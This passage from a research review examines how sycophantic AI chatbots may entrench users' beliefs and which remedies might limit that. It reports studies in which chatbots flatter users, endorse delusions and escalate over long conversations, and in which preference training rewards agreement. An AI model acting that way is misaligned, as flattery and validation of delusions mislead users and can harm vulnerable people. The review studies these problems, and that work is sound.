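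Both of these studies measured what chatbots write. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) instead measured people's views on a political issue, and compared arguing with an AI partner to doing a task without AI. Some participants had to argue for their own side and others for the opposite one. Among those arguing for their own side, the AI partner moved people 0.43 standard deviations further towards the opposing position than the task without AI did. It also seemed to reduce the difference in how they felt about the two sides, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those arguing against their own view, the AI partner made no difference to their position or to how they felt about the two sides.

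People who argued for their own side with an AI partner became more moderate, even though repeatedly stating one's own case can make a view more extreme. But a structured argument invites rebuttals. People who bring an opinion to an ordinary assistant usually haven't asked for a debate, and may get much less opposition.

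## What happens over long conversations and weeks of use

Most of the experiments so far measured people's views within minutes of a single conversation. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day could build up a large change from many small ones, but only if each change lasts until the next conversation. Suppose each conversation makes a user 2.5 points more extreme. After twelve conversations, she would be 30 points more extreme if nothing faded, 18 if a tenth of the accumulated change faded between conversations, and 4 if 60 percent did. Measuring views right after a single conversation can't show which of these is closest to the truth.

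### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks in early 2026. They randomly assigned each person to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal dilemmas, which they picked from a list of 16. The researchers had chosen dilemmas in which approval might do harm, such as whether to end a friendship or cut back on sleep.

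After each conversation, participants rated how certain they were of their own perspective, and these ratings stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. People with the agreeing chatbot were more certain than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one. The agreeing chatbot also had no measurable effect on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong. The agreeing and neutral groups differed by 0.01 standard deviations. With about 340 people in each group, the study could have missed an effect of up to roughly 0.15 standard deviations, but probably not a much larger one.

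This is good evidence that approval doesn't make people steadily surer of themselves in general. It's weaker evidence about any particular belief, because participants could discuss a different dilemma each time. Twelve conversations about a single issue, such as gun control, may entrench an opinion more than twelve about different dilemmas. The researchers also reset the chat history after each session, so the chatbot had no record of what a participant had said before.

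The agreeing chatbot did change where people wanted to take their problems. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to ask their chatbot for advice and how inclined to ask close friends and family. They still leaned slightly towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the agreeing chatbot than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and persisted without clearly growing. People's sense that the chatbot understood them did grow, and faster with the agreeing chatbot. Feeling understood statistically accounted for much of the shift in where people wanted advice, while certainty did not.

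People with the agreeing chatbot were also less satisfied with their contact with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent about as much time with others as before. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so these weekly results compare one chatbot with another and can't show whether using a chatbot at all makes people less satisfied with their contact with others.

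### Losing other people's objections

These social effects could entrench beliefs indirectly. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that friends and family can offer honest disagreement, and someone who takes her problems to a chatbot instead will hear less of it.

This could matter a lot because, in Chandra and colleagues' simulated spirals, a user's protection from a flattering chatbot depends on how many facts she hears elsewhere. A chatbot that does little harm to someone who often talks with friends may therefore do more harm to someone who has stopped asking them about things, even if it gives both the same replies.

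Nobody has tested this whole process. The trial found that people were more inclined to ask the chatbot, but it did not show that they asked their friends less. Their friends might not have objected anyway, since friends often take one's side too. The trial also never gave participants new evidence to see whether their beliefs had become harder to change.

### Conversations that turned delusional

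Researchers can't ethically try to induce a delusion, so the evidence on the most serious cases comes from people who have already had one. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Ashish Mehta and colleagues, analyses 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had delusional episodes while using them. Most of the 19 belonged to a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots. Many came to believe that the chatbot was sentient, or that they had made it so. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a companion study, found that the chatbots encouraged users' grandiose views of themselves and often used affectionate, intimate language.

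A language model classified 15 percent of the users' messages and 29 percent of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. Mehta and colleagues then estimated how much each such message raised the odds that later messages would also endorse a delusion. There are four possible paths, because a message from either the user or the chatbot can influence later messages from either one. On each path, a message's influence starts at strength β and fades at rate λ.

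influence after t turns = β × e^(−λt)

Influence is measured in log-odds, where adding 0.7 doubles the odds. The half-life is the number of turns before half the influence fades, counting only turns by the party being influenced. The third column of figures is calculated from the formula, and the last shows how much influence had built up on average from all earlier messages.

| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Left after three turns | Average accumulated influence |
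|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.56 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate influence on the chatbot, but almost none of it was left three turns later. When a chatbot endorsed a delusion, the effect on its own later messages lasted much longer, and chatbots did this often enough that each endorsement added new influence before the old had faded. On average, this self-influence roughly tripled the odds that a chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, while each other path of influence raised the odds of the outcome it affected by half or less.

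A chatbot's consistency with itself thus seems to have sustained delusions more than its agreement with the user did. This makes sense because a language model computes each reply from text that includes its own earlier replies. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that a Llama model sometimes gave different answers to the same question in different conversations, and generally did so more often when the conversation had stayed on one topic. If a user says something grandiose once and the chatbot endorses it, that endorsement may keep shaping its replies after she has moved on.

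The researchers' model also fitted the data much better when it allowed the chatbot's messages to influence the user's than when it assumed that influence ran only from user to chatbot. This is evidence against the idea that the chatbots merely reflected delusions that would have developed the same way without them.

But the analysis doesn't prove that the chatbots caused anything. It shows that delusional messages from a chatbot help to predict later ones from the user, and something else could cause both. A user who hasn't slept for two nights may write stranger and stranger messages for an hour whatever the chatbot replies. The chatbot's apparent consistency with itself may also have another explanation. If a conversation stays on the subject of a sentient machine, the chatbot may keep endorsing the idea because of the subject, not because it endorsed it before. The language model that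 marked the messages was also given the three preceding messages, which could have made neighbouring messages look more alike than they were.

The sample limits the conclusions too. All 19 people had delusional episodes, and most had sought out a support group, so their conversations can't show how often chatbots lead to delusions or what happens to ordinary users with firm opinions. At least ten of them mostly used GPT-4o, a model known for flattery. The researchers recorded what people wrote but didn't measure how sure they were or how they would have responded to contrary evidence.

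### Twenty turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5

An audit can show how chatbots change over a conversation without involving anyone vulnerable. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a trusting user who was open to being led into strange ideas. Each conversation opened with one of 14 messages about signs of mania, conspiracies or half-formed theories, and ran for 20 turns. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both on the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied the messages across by hand, and through the programming interface (API) for software developers. They ran 56 conversations in total.

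Two research assistants graded every reply, rating the strength of each instance of a harmful or protective behaviour from 1 to 3. The figures below are the average totals of these ratings per reply. Harmful behaviours include reinforcing delusions, raising the emotional stakes and flattering the user, while protective ones include pushing back and suggesting outside help.

| | Harmful behaviours | Protective behaviours | Flattery | Pushing back |
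|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, programming interface | 12.70 | 0.29 | 1.98 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 | 1.66 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, programming interface | 1.95 | 5.05 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, although it still flattered the user more than it pushed back. GPT-4o looked far worse through the API than on the ChatGPT website, even though OpenAI provides the API version so that people can test what ChatGPT users get. Most audits use the API because it's cheaper, so they may misjudge what the public sees.

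On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions about equally in the first few turns but differed sharply in the second half of the conversation. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less and less afterwards, while GPT-5 suggested it increasingly towards the end. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o calmed the user and recommended professional help during the first five turns, then began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh. Testing only first replies would have missed most of the difference between the models.

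The results also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 tests of GPT-5 through the programming interface with another researcher's tests from August. The model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour in August, but more protective than harmful behaviour in October.

With 14 conversations for each version, the averages are rough, and the two assistants' scores agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41). The simulated user also reacted to each reply, so a chatbot that encouraged a strange idea got a stranger message back, which could prompt it to go further. The audit therefore can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of a more deluded user.

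### Longer histories

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by replaying real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals. They gave each model a transcript up to one of the user's messages and recorded its reply. Every test used the original transcript, so the model's replies couldn't change what the user said later. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion, in 15.6 percent of tests, compared with about 50 percent for GPT-4o.

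The researchers then gave the model more of the earlier conversation. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. The increase remained after they accounted for how often the chatbot had behaved this way in its earlier replies. A chatbot's consistency with its own past statements therefore can't be the only reason it gets worse as a delusional conversation goes on.

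Models also differ in how they handle a long conversation. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested models at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116 turns of a conversation with someone who believed reality was a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini scored highest for risk and lowest for safety. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that the study covered only five models and used a less controlled script, which adapted during the conversation.

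The content of earlier messages seems to matter more than their number, so length alone probably isn't what entrenches users' beliefs. In simulated conversations in *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusion-related language increased over time among users designed to be prone to it, but stayed stable or decreased slightly among the others.

### Memory and personalization

Many assistants now keep notes about their users and add them to later conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes models more agreeable. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for verdicts on ten quarrels in which Reddit's readers had blamed the person who posted. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no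 hint that the user had done something wrong.

Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation, or with a short profile based on that conversation. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the conversation | Change with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
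| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the models, the summary profile had more effect than the full conversation. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information. Being told to tailor an answer to someone may make a model more likely to side with them. The increase isn't inevitable, since it didn't occur in GPT-5.1.

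Models can adapt to a user's political views only if they can infer them. The researchers asked two of the models to explain a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Giving the models the student's conversation made no significant difference on average, but when a model could accurately infer the student's politics, the match rose by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Most of the students' conversations were about coursework and everyday life, but someone who often discusses politics with an assistant gives it much more evidence of their views.

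A larger test from Meta separates the effect of personal information from that of context length. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to elicit agreement when the model should have corrected or qualified the user's claim. Here is how different kinds of context changed the rate of inappropriate agreement, averaged over the models.

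| What came before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +7.0 |
| The same profile, then a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding | +2.4 |
| A long personal conversation, without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long conversation about science, mathematics and coding, without a profile | −1.5 |

The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to a match between the profile and the message. But a personal conversation with a different invented user also raised agreement a little. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that personal and social content makes models more agreeable, while a long technical conversation makes them slightly less so.

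Their average increase is much smaller than most of those Jain and colleagues found with profiles. The two studies used different models, questions and definitions of sycophancy, and both relied on a language model to judge the replies. Both found that a profile can make a model side with a user more, but that it has little effect on some models.

Neither study measured anyone's beliefs, but they suggest that the three-week trial may understate the effects of an assistant that remembers its users. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a chatbot that was equally agreeable in every conversation. An assistant that learns a user's opinions may become more agreeable over the weeks, and its approval may also seem better informed. A trial that randomly turned memory on or off for several months could show whether memory further entrenches users' beliefs.

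### When everyone learns from the same chatbot

Feedback can also build up across a population. Developers train chatbots partly on what people write and prefer, people pick up ideas from the chatbots, and the next models learn from those people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could lead a population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change.

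In their mathematical model, many people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each makes new observations of it, which are correct on average but imprecise. A chatbot reports a combination of everyone's current beliefs, and people combine that report with their own observations. They treat the report as independent evidence, although their own earlier beliefs helped to produce it. Enke and Zimmermann found the same double-counting in their experiment, but in this model it recurs in every round.

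The outcome depends on how much weight old evidence has after going from people to the chatbot and back.

round-trip factor = number of users × weight the chatbot gives each user × weight each user gives the chatbot

Suppose there are 100 users and both weights are 0.11, so each side heavily discounts what the other reports. The factor is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.21, so old evidence gains 21 percent in weight on every round trip. After 20 round trips, it counts for 45 times as much as it should. New observations have too little weight to correct the estimate, and everyone becomes certain of one that reflects the errors in the earliest observations. If both weights are 0.09, the factor is 0.81, which is below the threshold of 1, so old evidence fades and people eventually reach the truth.

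The threshold is easy to cross only if the chatbot gives each user the same weight however many users there are. If it averaged 100 people's beliefs, each would get a weight of 0.01. The factor would then equal the weight that users give the chatbot, and would pass 1 only if they trusted the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. Their proof shows that the final estimate will be wrong, but not that it will be far from the truth. The model also leaves out that real people talk to each other and check facts.

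The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, held opinions on a question such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Over many rounds, they consulted an "authority" that was really summarising their own opinions. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. The loop can therefore work with opinions as well as numbers, but copies of one language model may defer to an authority, and to each other's wording, much more readily than people do.

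Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Bisbee and colleagues also used. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the hypothesis is right, this variety should shrink over time. It shrank in messages to GPT-4 but grew in messages to GPT-3.5.

They also predicted that the trend would turn downward whenever a new model version replaced an old one, because the new version would have learned from more recent human writing. On their main measure, this happened at all three replacements in the data. When they followed the most active users individually, variety fell after replacements on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

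Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, but it may be weaker than that. The range of ideas in people's messages could narrow without their beliefs changing, perhaps because they have learned which tasks the chatbot is good at. The data also can't show that a new version of the chatbot absorbed beliefs from users of the old one, which is the essential step in the loop.

Lock-in would also differ from what most people fear about echoing. Two residents could become entrenched in their views on closing Main Street in either of these ways (the figures are invented).

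| | Supporter | Opponent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| After both adopt a shared view | 66 | 62 | 4 |
| After each hardens in their own view | 97 | 7 | 90 |

A chatbot that adapts to each user makes the outcome in the table's last row more likely, while one that gives everyone the same answer favors the outcome in the row above it. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

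The narrower gap that Conlon and Schwardmann found among their participants is reassuring about polarization, but it can't rule out lock-in, because people settling on the same views would also narrow the gap. Two people who settle on the same mistake are unlikely to point it out to each other, whereas two who harden in opposing views can still hear each other's objections.

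## Training and design choices that limit entrenchment

Developers can try to prevent entrenchment during training, while the model composes a reply, or through the information and controls they give users. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies by scoring the model's replies, and few have checked whether the remedies affect users' beliefs. This matters because Rathje and colleagues found that, on politics, approval without facts had no more effect than disagreement without facts. A remedy might therefore remove every "You're absolutely right" and still leave users with the same one-sided selection of facts.

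### Changing what training rewards

Preference training can turn raters' mild liking for agreement into a model's habit of agreeing, so one remedy is to change what the training rewards. Myra Cheng, who led the audit of eleven models, thinks companies may have to retrain their systems to favour different answers, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*. Developers could ask raters to judge accuracy separately from how pleasant a reply is, or subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that would stop preference training from making sycophancy more common.

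In the earlier example, raters' mild preference for the echo raised its reward by 0.41, and training took the model from echoing half the time to echoing 88 percent of the time. A penalty of 0.41 on the echo would cancel this. But a penalty on all agreement would also apply when the user is right. Suppose raters in those cases prefer plain agreement to a needless objection 70 times in 100. The table shows how often the model would agree after training, with β at 0.2 as before.

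| | Reward gap in favour of agreeing | Agrees after training |
|---|---|---|
| Echo or balanced answer, no penalty | 0.41 | 88% |
| Echo or balanced answer, with penalty | 0 | 50% |
| User is right, no penalty | 0.85 | 99% |
| User is right, with penalty | 0.44 | 90% |

The penalty removes the model's incentive to echo users, but it also makes the model object to one in ten correct users, up from about one in seventy. Avoiding this side effect requires a reward that depends on whether the user is right, which is easy to check for a sum but very hard for advice about a friendship.

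Training models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, as Ibrahim and colleagues found in a separate paper in *Nature*. Although a reader can distinguish tone from agreement in a single reply, training that targets one may change the other.

### Training for the same answer whatever the user thinks

Another approach is to teach the model that the user's opinion is irrelevant to what is true. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested this on Google's PaLM models. Before this training, larger models and models trained to follow instructions were more likely to repeat the user's view on questions without a correct answer. They also agreed with plainly wrong sums when the user did.

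To fix this, the researchers trained the models further on artificial examples in which a user gives an opinion about a claim, but the right answer depends only on the claim. Because the opinion doesn't help predict the answer, the model learns to disregard it. Afterwards the models repeated users' opinions less often and stopped agreeing with the incorrect sums. The method worked best when the researchers first removed claims that the model couldn't judge for itself, presumably because a model can't learn to rely on knowledge it doesn't have.

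These models are several generations old, and the tests measured their answers rather than users' beliefs. The method also works better for arithmetic than for advice, because some personal details should change the advice. A supporter and an opponent of closing Main Street should get the same facts about traffic, but someone who mentions that she uses a wheelchair should get a different answer from someone who doesn't. A model could also pass the test perfectly by giving everyone the same slanted answer.

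### Written principles

Developers also train models to follow constitutions or model specs, which *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes as public statements of the values, priorities and behaviours that a company wants its system to show. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models not to flatter users and to encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on Claude. In its Model Spec, OpenAI allows a model to acknowledge why a user holds a view but tells it not to change its position just to agree.

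OpenAI published that rule in February 2025, two months before it released the GPT-4o update it had to withdraw, so the rule evidently didn't prevent that failure. Outsiders can still judge the model's behaviour against a written principle, but the principle only describes the developer's aim, and tests are needed to show how close the model comes to it.

### Instructions against agreeing

Developers can make a model less agreeable without retraining it by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that most products put in front of every conversation. Changing these takes almost no effort. In his audit of Gemini, Keough compared two such prompts with none. The simple one told the model to put truth above agreement and to challenge any false premise. The elaborate one made it take three steps before answering: identify any persona the user was adopting, check the claims, and decide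 whether to challenge them.

Without instructions, the models averaged 2.21 on the five-point sycophancy scale. The elaborate prompt reduced this to 1.42 and the simple one to 1.16. The simple prompt did better in seven of the eight models. On demands for praise, where the models had been most sycophantic, it cut the average from 3.27 to 1.28. Keough calls this a drop of 60.9 percent, but the scale starts at 1, so the prompt removed nearly 90 percent of the measured sycophancy.

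Every prompt in the audit invited sycophancy, so a model that contradicted every user would have scored very well. The audit would have needed a second set of prompts, from users who were right, to detect needless contradiction.

Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech tested a similar instruction in 1,280 simulated conversations with users who held delusional beliefs. Lee reports that telling eight models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user cut replies affirming a delusion by 73.8 percent. Having the model check its own reply before sending it raised the reduction to 77 percent. The researchers point out that they didn't test the method on real people or show that it prevents harm.

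An instruction may also lose its effect during a conversation. Ghosh and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models drifted noticeably from the persona in their instructions within about eight turns. If current models still do this, a prompt that works on the first reply may have little effect by the fiftieth, and GPT-4o did worst in long conversations. Developers could repeat the instruction during the conversation, but they would need to test that in long conversations too.

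### Turning a statement into a question

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a remedy that changes the user's message instead of the model's instructions. Their paper, *Ask Don't Tell*, began with 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. They turned each question into ten statements with the same content. Some were flat assertions. Others began with words like "I believe" or "I am convinced", or attributed the view to "the user". Half of the statements affirmed the claim and half denied it.

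GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 versions of the prompts, and two language models rated the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15. Answers to questions scored close to zero. Answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on average, and scores rose as the user expressed more certainty, from plain assertions to beliefs to convictions.

The researchers then tried rewriting statements as questions before a model answered them. In one version, the answering model did the rewriting. In another, a separate model rewrote the message and passed on only the question. They compared both versions with an instruction not to be sycophantic and with a control prompt that contained no remedy.

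Their statistical model gives each method a score in log-odds, so the difference between two scores converts to an odds ratio. The last column below shows each method's odds of producing a reply above any given level of sycophancy, divided by the control's odds.

| Method | Log-odds score | Odds relative to the control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.13 | 1 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.54 |
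| The same model rewrites, then answers | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| A separate model rewrites and passes on only the question | −0.55 | 0.19 |

Replacing "I" with "the user" had only a small effect, and did less than the plain instruction.

The separate rewriter probably works best because the model that answers never receives the user's opinion. If a supporter and an opponent of closing Main Street to cars both write in, and the rewriter turns both messages into "Should the town close Main Street to cars?", the two will get much the same answer. But the rewriter may also remove things the answer should take into account, such as the user's fear of crossing the road.

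Some of the improvement may come from the scoring. The judges looked for signs such as excessive agreement and alignment with the user's preferences, which are hard to find in a reply to someone who hasn't expressed any. Two of the three models tested also served as judges. None of the topics was political, and nobody measured what readers of these answers came to believe. Still, the method affects which content a model selects as well as its tone, since a model can't choose facts to suit a view it hasn't seen.

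### Supplying the other side

The remedies so far try to remove the user's influence on the reply. A chatbot could instead give the user the best argument against her view. This remedy has the most evidence about its effect on people's beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

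That experiment shows that evidence can shift even firmly held beliefs, but its chatbot was instructed to persuade, on subjects where one side was mostly wrong. Later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and by Conlon and Schwardmann, suggest that evidence can shift beliefs more widely. Political chatbots changed people's views most when they relied on facts, and even a flattering chatbot moderated users' choices if enough of its points went against their leanings.

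*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) tested a milder version on opinions, using four chatbots that ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" chatbot was told to judge claims on their merits, point out problems in the user's reasoning, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. Two sycophantic chatbots were told to agree, one gently and one strongly, and a baseline chatbot had no instructions of this kind. Two hundred people each talked to one of the chatbots about three policies: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

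The instructions changed the model's behavior. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a different answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the baseline and 8.7 percent for the strongly sycophantic version. In another test, the objective version agreed with the user's stated view 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent for the baseline.

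The effect on people was much smaller. The four groups didn't differ significantly in how often participants changed their opinions, though people who talked to the objective chatbot were more likely than those who talked to the baseline to end up less confident. With only about 50 people per chatbot, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions. Still, a large improvement on a benchmark may not produce a similar change in what people believe.

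Cheng suggests an easier way to get a contrary point into a reply by having the chatbot begin with "Wait a minute." A language model continues the text it already has, so an opening that expresses doubt makes an objection more likely to follow. Her co-author Cinoo Lee suggests that, in a quarrel, an assistant could acknowledge the user's feelings and also ask what the other person might be feeling. Both ideas seem sensible, especially since replies that took the user's side in their experiments seldom considered the other person. However, O'Brien reports no test of either idea.

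A chatbot that always supplied the strongest objection would also be biased, because it would argue against users even when they were right. As the number puzzle suggested, a fair sample of the evidence may do more good than opposition. When most of the evidence supports the user's view, giving a fair sample means mostly agreeing with the user.

### One message under each remedy

Suppose a user writes, "I'm convinced the town should close Main Street to cars. It'll halve accidents, and everyone who lives here wants it." These invented replies show what each remedy is meant to produce.

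| Remedy | Reply |
|---|---|
| None | "You're absolutely right. Halving accidents would justify it on its own, and it's what the whole town wants." |
| Approving language removed | "Closing Main Street would halve accidents, and residents want it." |
| Reward that penalises undeserved agreement | "It may well make the street safer, but I don't know of anything that supports a figure as high as half." |
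| Training for the same answer whatever the view | "A closure would make the street quieter and easier to cross. It might also send traffic into the streets behind and make deliveries harder." |
| Instruction to challenge false premises | "I can't confirm that accidents would halve, and it's unlikely that every resident agrees." |
| Statement turned into a question | "Whether the town should close the street depends largely on where the cars would go instead." |
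| Strongest contrary point | "The best argument against it is that accidents could simply move to the streets behind. Has the town looked into that?" |

The second row is the least useful because it repeats both of the user's doubtful claims in a more neutral tone. Ibrahim and colleagues used a second model to strip validating language from replies, but they also checked that the resulting chatbot was neutral. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, a neutral tone didn't weaken the effect of approval. A neutral tone could also make an echo harder to notice.

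### Warnings, memory and a choice of style

A general warning that chatbots flatter people is of little use to users who don't recognise a flattering reply when they get one. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the study by Cheng and colleagues, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models can be flattering but don't realise that this is making them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. Participants in the study rated the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots as equally objective. One reason may be that the agreeing replies seldom told users outright that they were right, and instead supported them in neutral, academic-sounding language.

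In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a warning helped a great deal but did not completely protect even ideal reasoners. A reminder about what is missing looks more promising for real people. In Enke's experiment, a prompt to think about the hidden numbers cut people's error by about half. A chatbot could similarly end a one-sided reply with "I've mostly given you reasons in favour. Would you like the ones against?" Nobody seems to have tested whether that changes what users believe, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave warnings and reflective prompts to future work.

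Lee recommends that users ask for the strongest objection first, list the options without revealing which one they prefer, and talk to at least one person before a major decision. Hiding a preference is similar to turning a statement into a question, so there is some evidence that it changes the reply. It may matter most when someone is upset, which is also when Lee admits it is hardest to do.

Memory controls could help by keeping a user's opinions out of later conversations. A profile of the user makes many models more agreeable, so deleting it should make those models somewhat less agreeable, though it has little effect on some models. Turning off all memory would also lose harmless facts, such as a food allergy. A better control might let a developer or user keep those facts and leave out political views, though a model could still infer some views from the facts that remain.

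Some companies now let users choose a chatbot's personality. Whether this limits entrenchment depends on what the settings change. In *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne describes research at MIT that separates "verbal" sycophancy, meaning flattery and reassurance, from "numerical" sycophancy, in which the model moves a factual answer towards what the user believes. A nervous new employee might benefit from reassurance without needing the facts adjusted. The MIT team is running an experiment that varies both kinds in a chatbot's answers to see how people's judgements change. If encouragement proves harmless when the facts stay fixed, developers could let users choose the tone but not which facts the chatbot presents.

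### Whether people would use a less agreeable assistant

These remedies will achieve little if people switch to a product that agrees with them more. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by having 500 people discuss a personal situation with three chatbots, labelled only Models A, B and C. One agreed with the user, one was neutral and one challenged the user. After three exchanges with each, 54.6 percent said they would most like to keep talking to the agreeing chatbot.

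People who chose the chatbot that simply agreed with them were more likely to say that it understood them best than people who chose either of the others, and more likely to call it the easiest to talk to than those who chose the challenging one. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, and that most of the responsibility falls on the people who build the models. However, nearly half of the participants preferred a chatbot that didn't simply agree with them, which looks like a substantial market.

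Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study seem to have preferred the less sycophantic chatbot. After each decision, they rated how useful and enjoyable their chatbot had been, and made a choice that could determine whether they got the same one again. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline. Fewer people wanted it again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

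The two results are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, with a more sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one from which they had removed the validating language that ordinary models produce. People may well prefer about as much agreement as they now get to either more or less, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to that preferred level.

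Two other experiments had similar results. Braden Hall and William Hart found that people were more eager to use a chatbot again if it had affirmed them than if it had challenged them, and that they liked the default model about as much as the affirming one. Naveed and Fain found that people rated an objective chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than the baseline and two sycophantic versions, and less trustworthy than the baseline. Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the baseline.

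The topic of conversation probably matters too. Many participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment could earn more by choosing well, so they had a reason to value information. Someone describing a row with her sister may mainly want sympathy. This is more worrying because people don't always keep the two kinds of conversation apart. In a Korean government survey that Lee cites, 44.1 percent of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8 percent of those said they had followed its advice in a major decision such as leaving a job or a partner.

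A company that made its assistant much less agreeable would therefore risk losing some approval, at least at first. The loss may not be large. Naveed and Fain's second study had 198 people revise emails with feedback from one of the four chatbots, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between the chatbots, so the objective version was no worse at the job. None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether they would come to value a chatbot that had talked them out of a mistake. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy among the 54 other models they tested, which is some evidence that competition isn't steadily making the problem worse.

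People in Ibrahim's study chose the agreeing chatbot because they felt understood, but research on listening shows that a listener can make people feel understood while openly disagreeing. A chatbot might therefore keep much of that appeal by restating the user's view accurately, checking that it has understood, and then giving the evidence on both sides. Telling a chatbot to be respectful may not be enough. Naveed and Fain gave their objective chatbot that instruction, and people still found it less respectful than the others.

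### The assistant's own influence

When an assistant stops echoing its users, its developer largely determines what it says instead. Critics can reasonably object that this replaces the user's bias with the company's, whereas an echoed opinion was at least the user's own to begin with. If hundreds of millions of people get the same objections from the same few models, a small slant in those objections could move public opinion.

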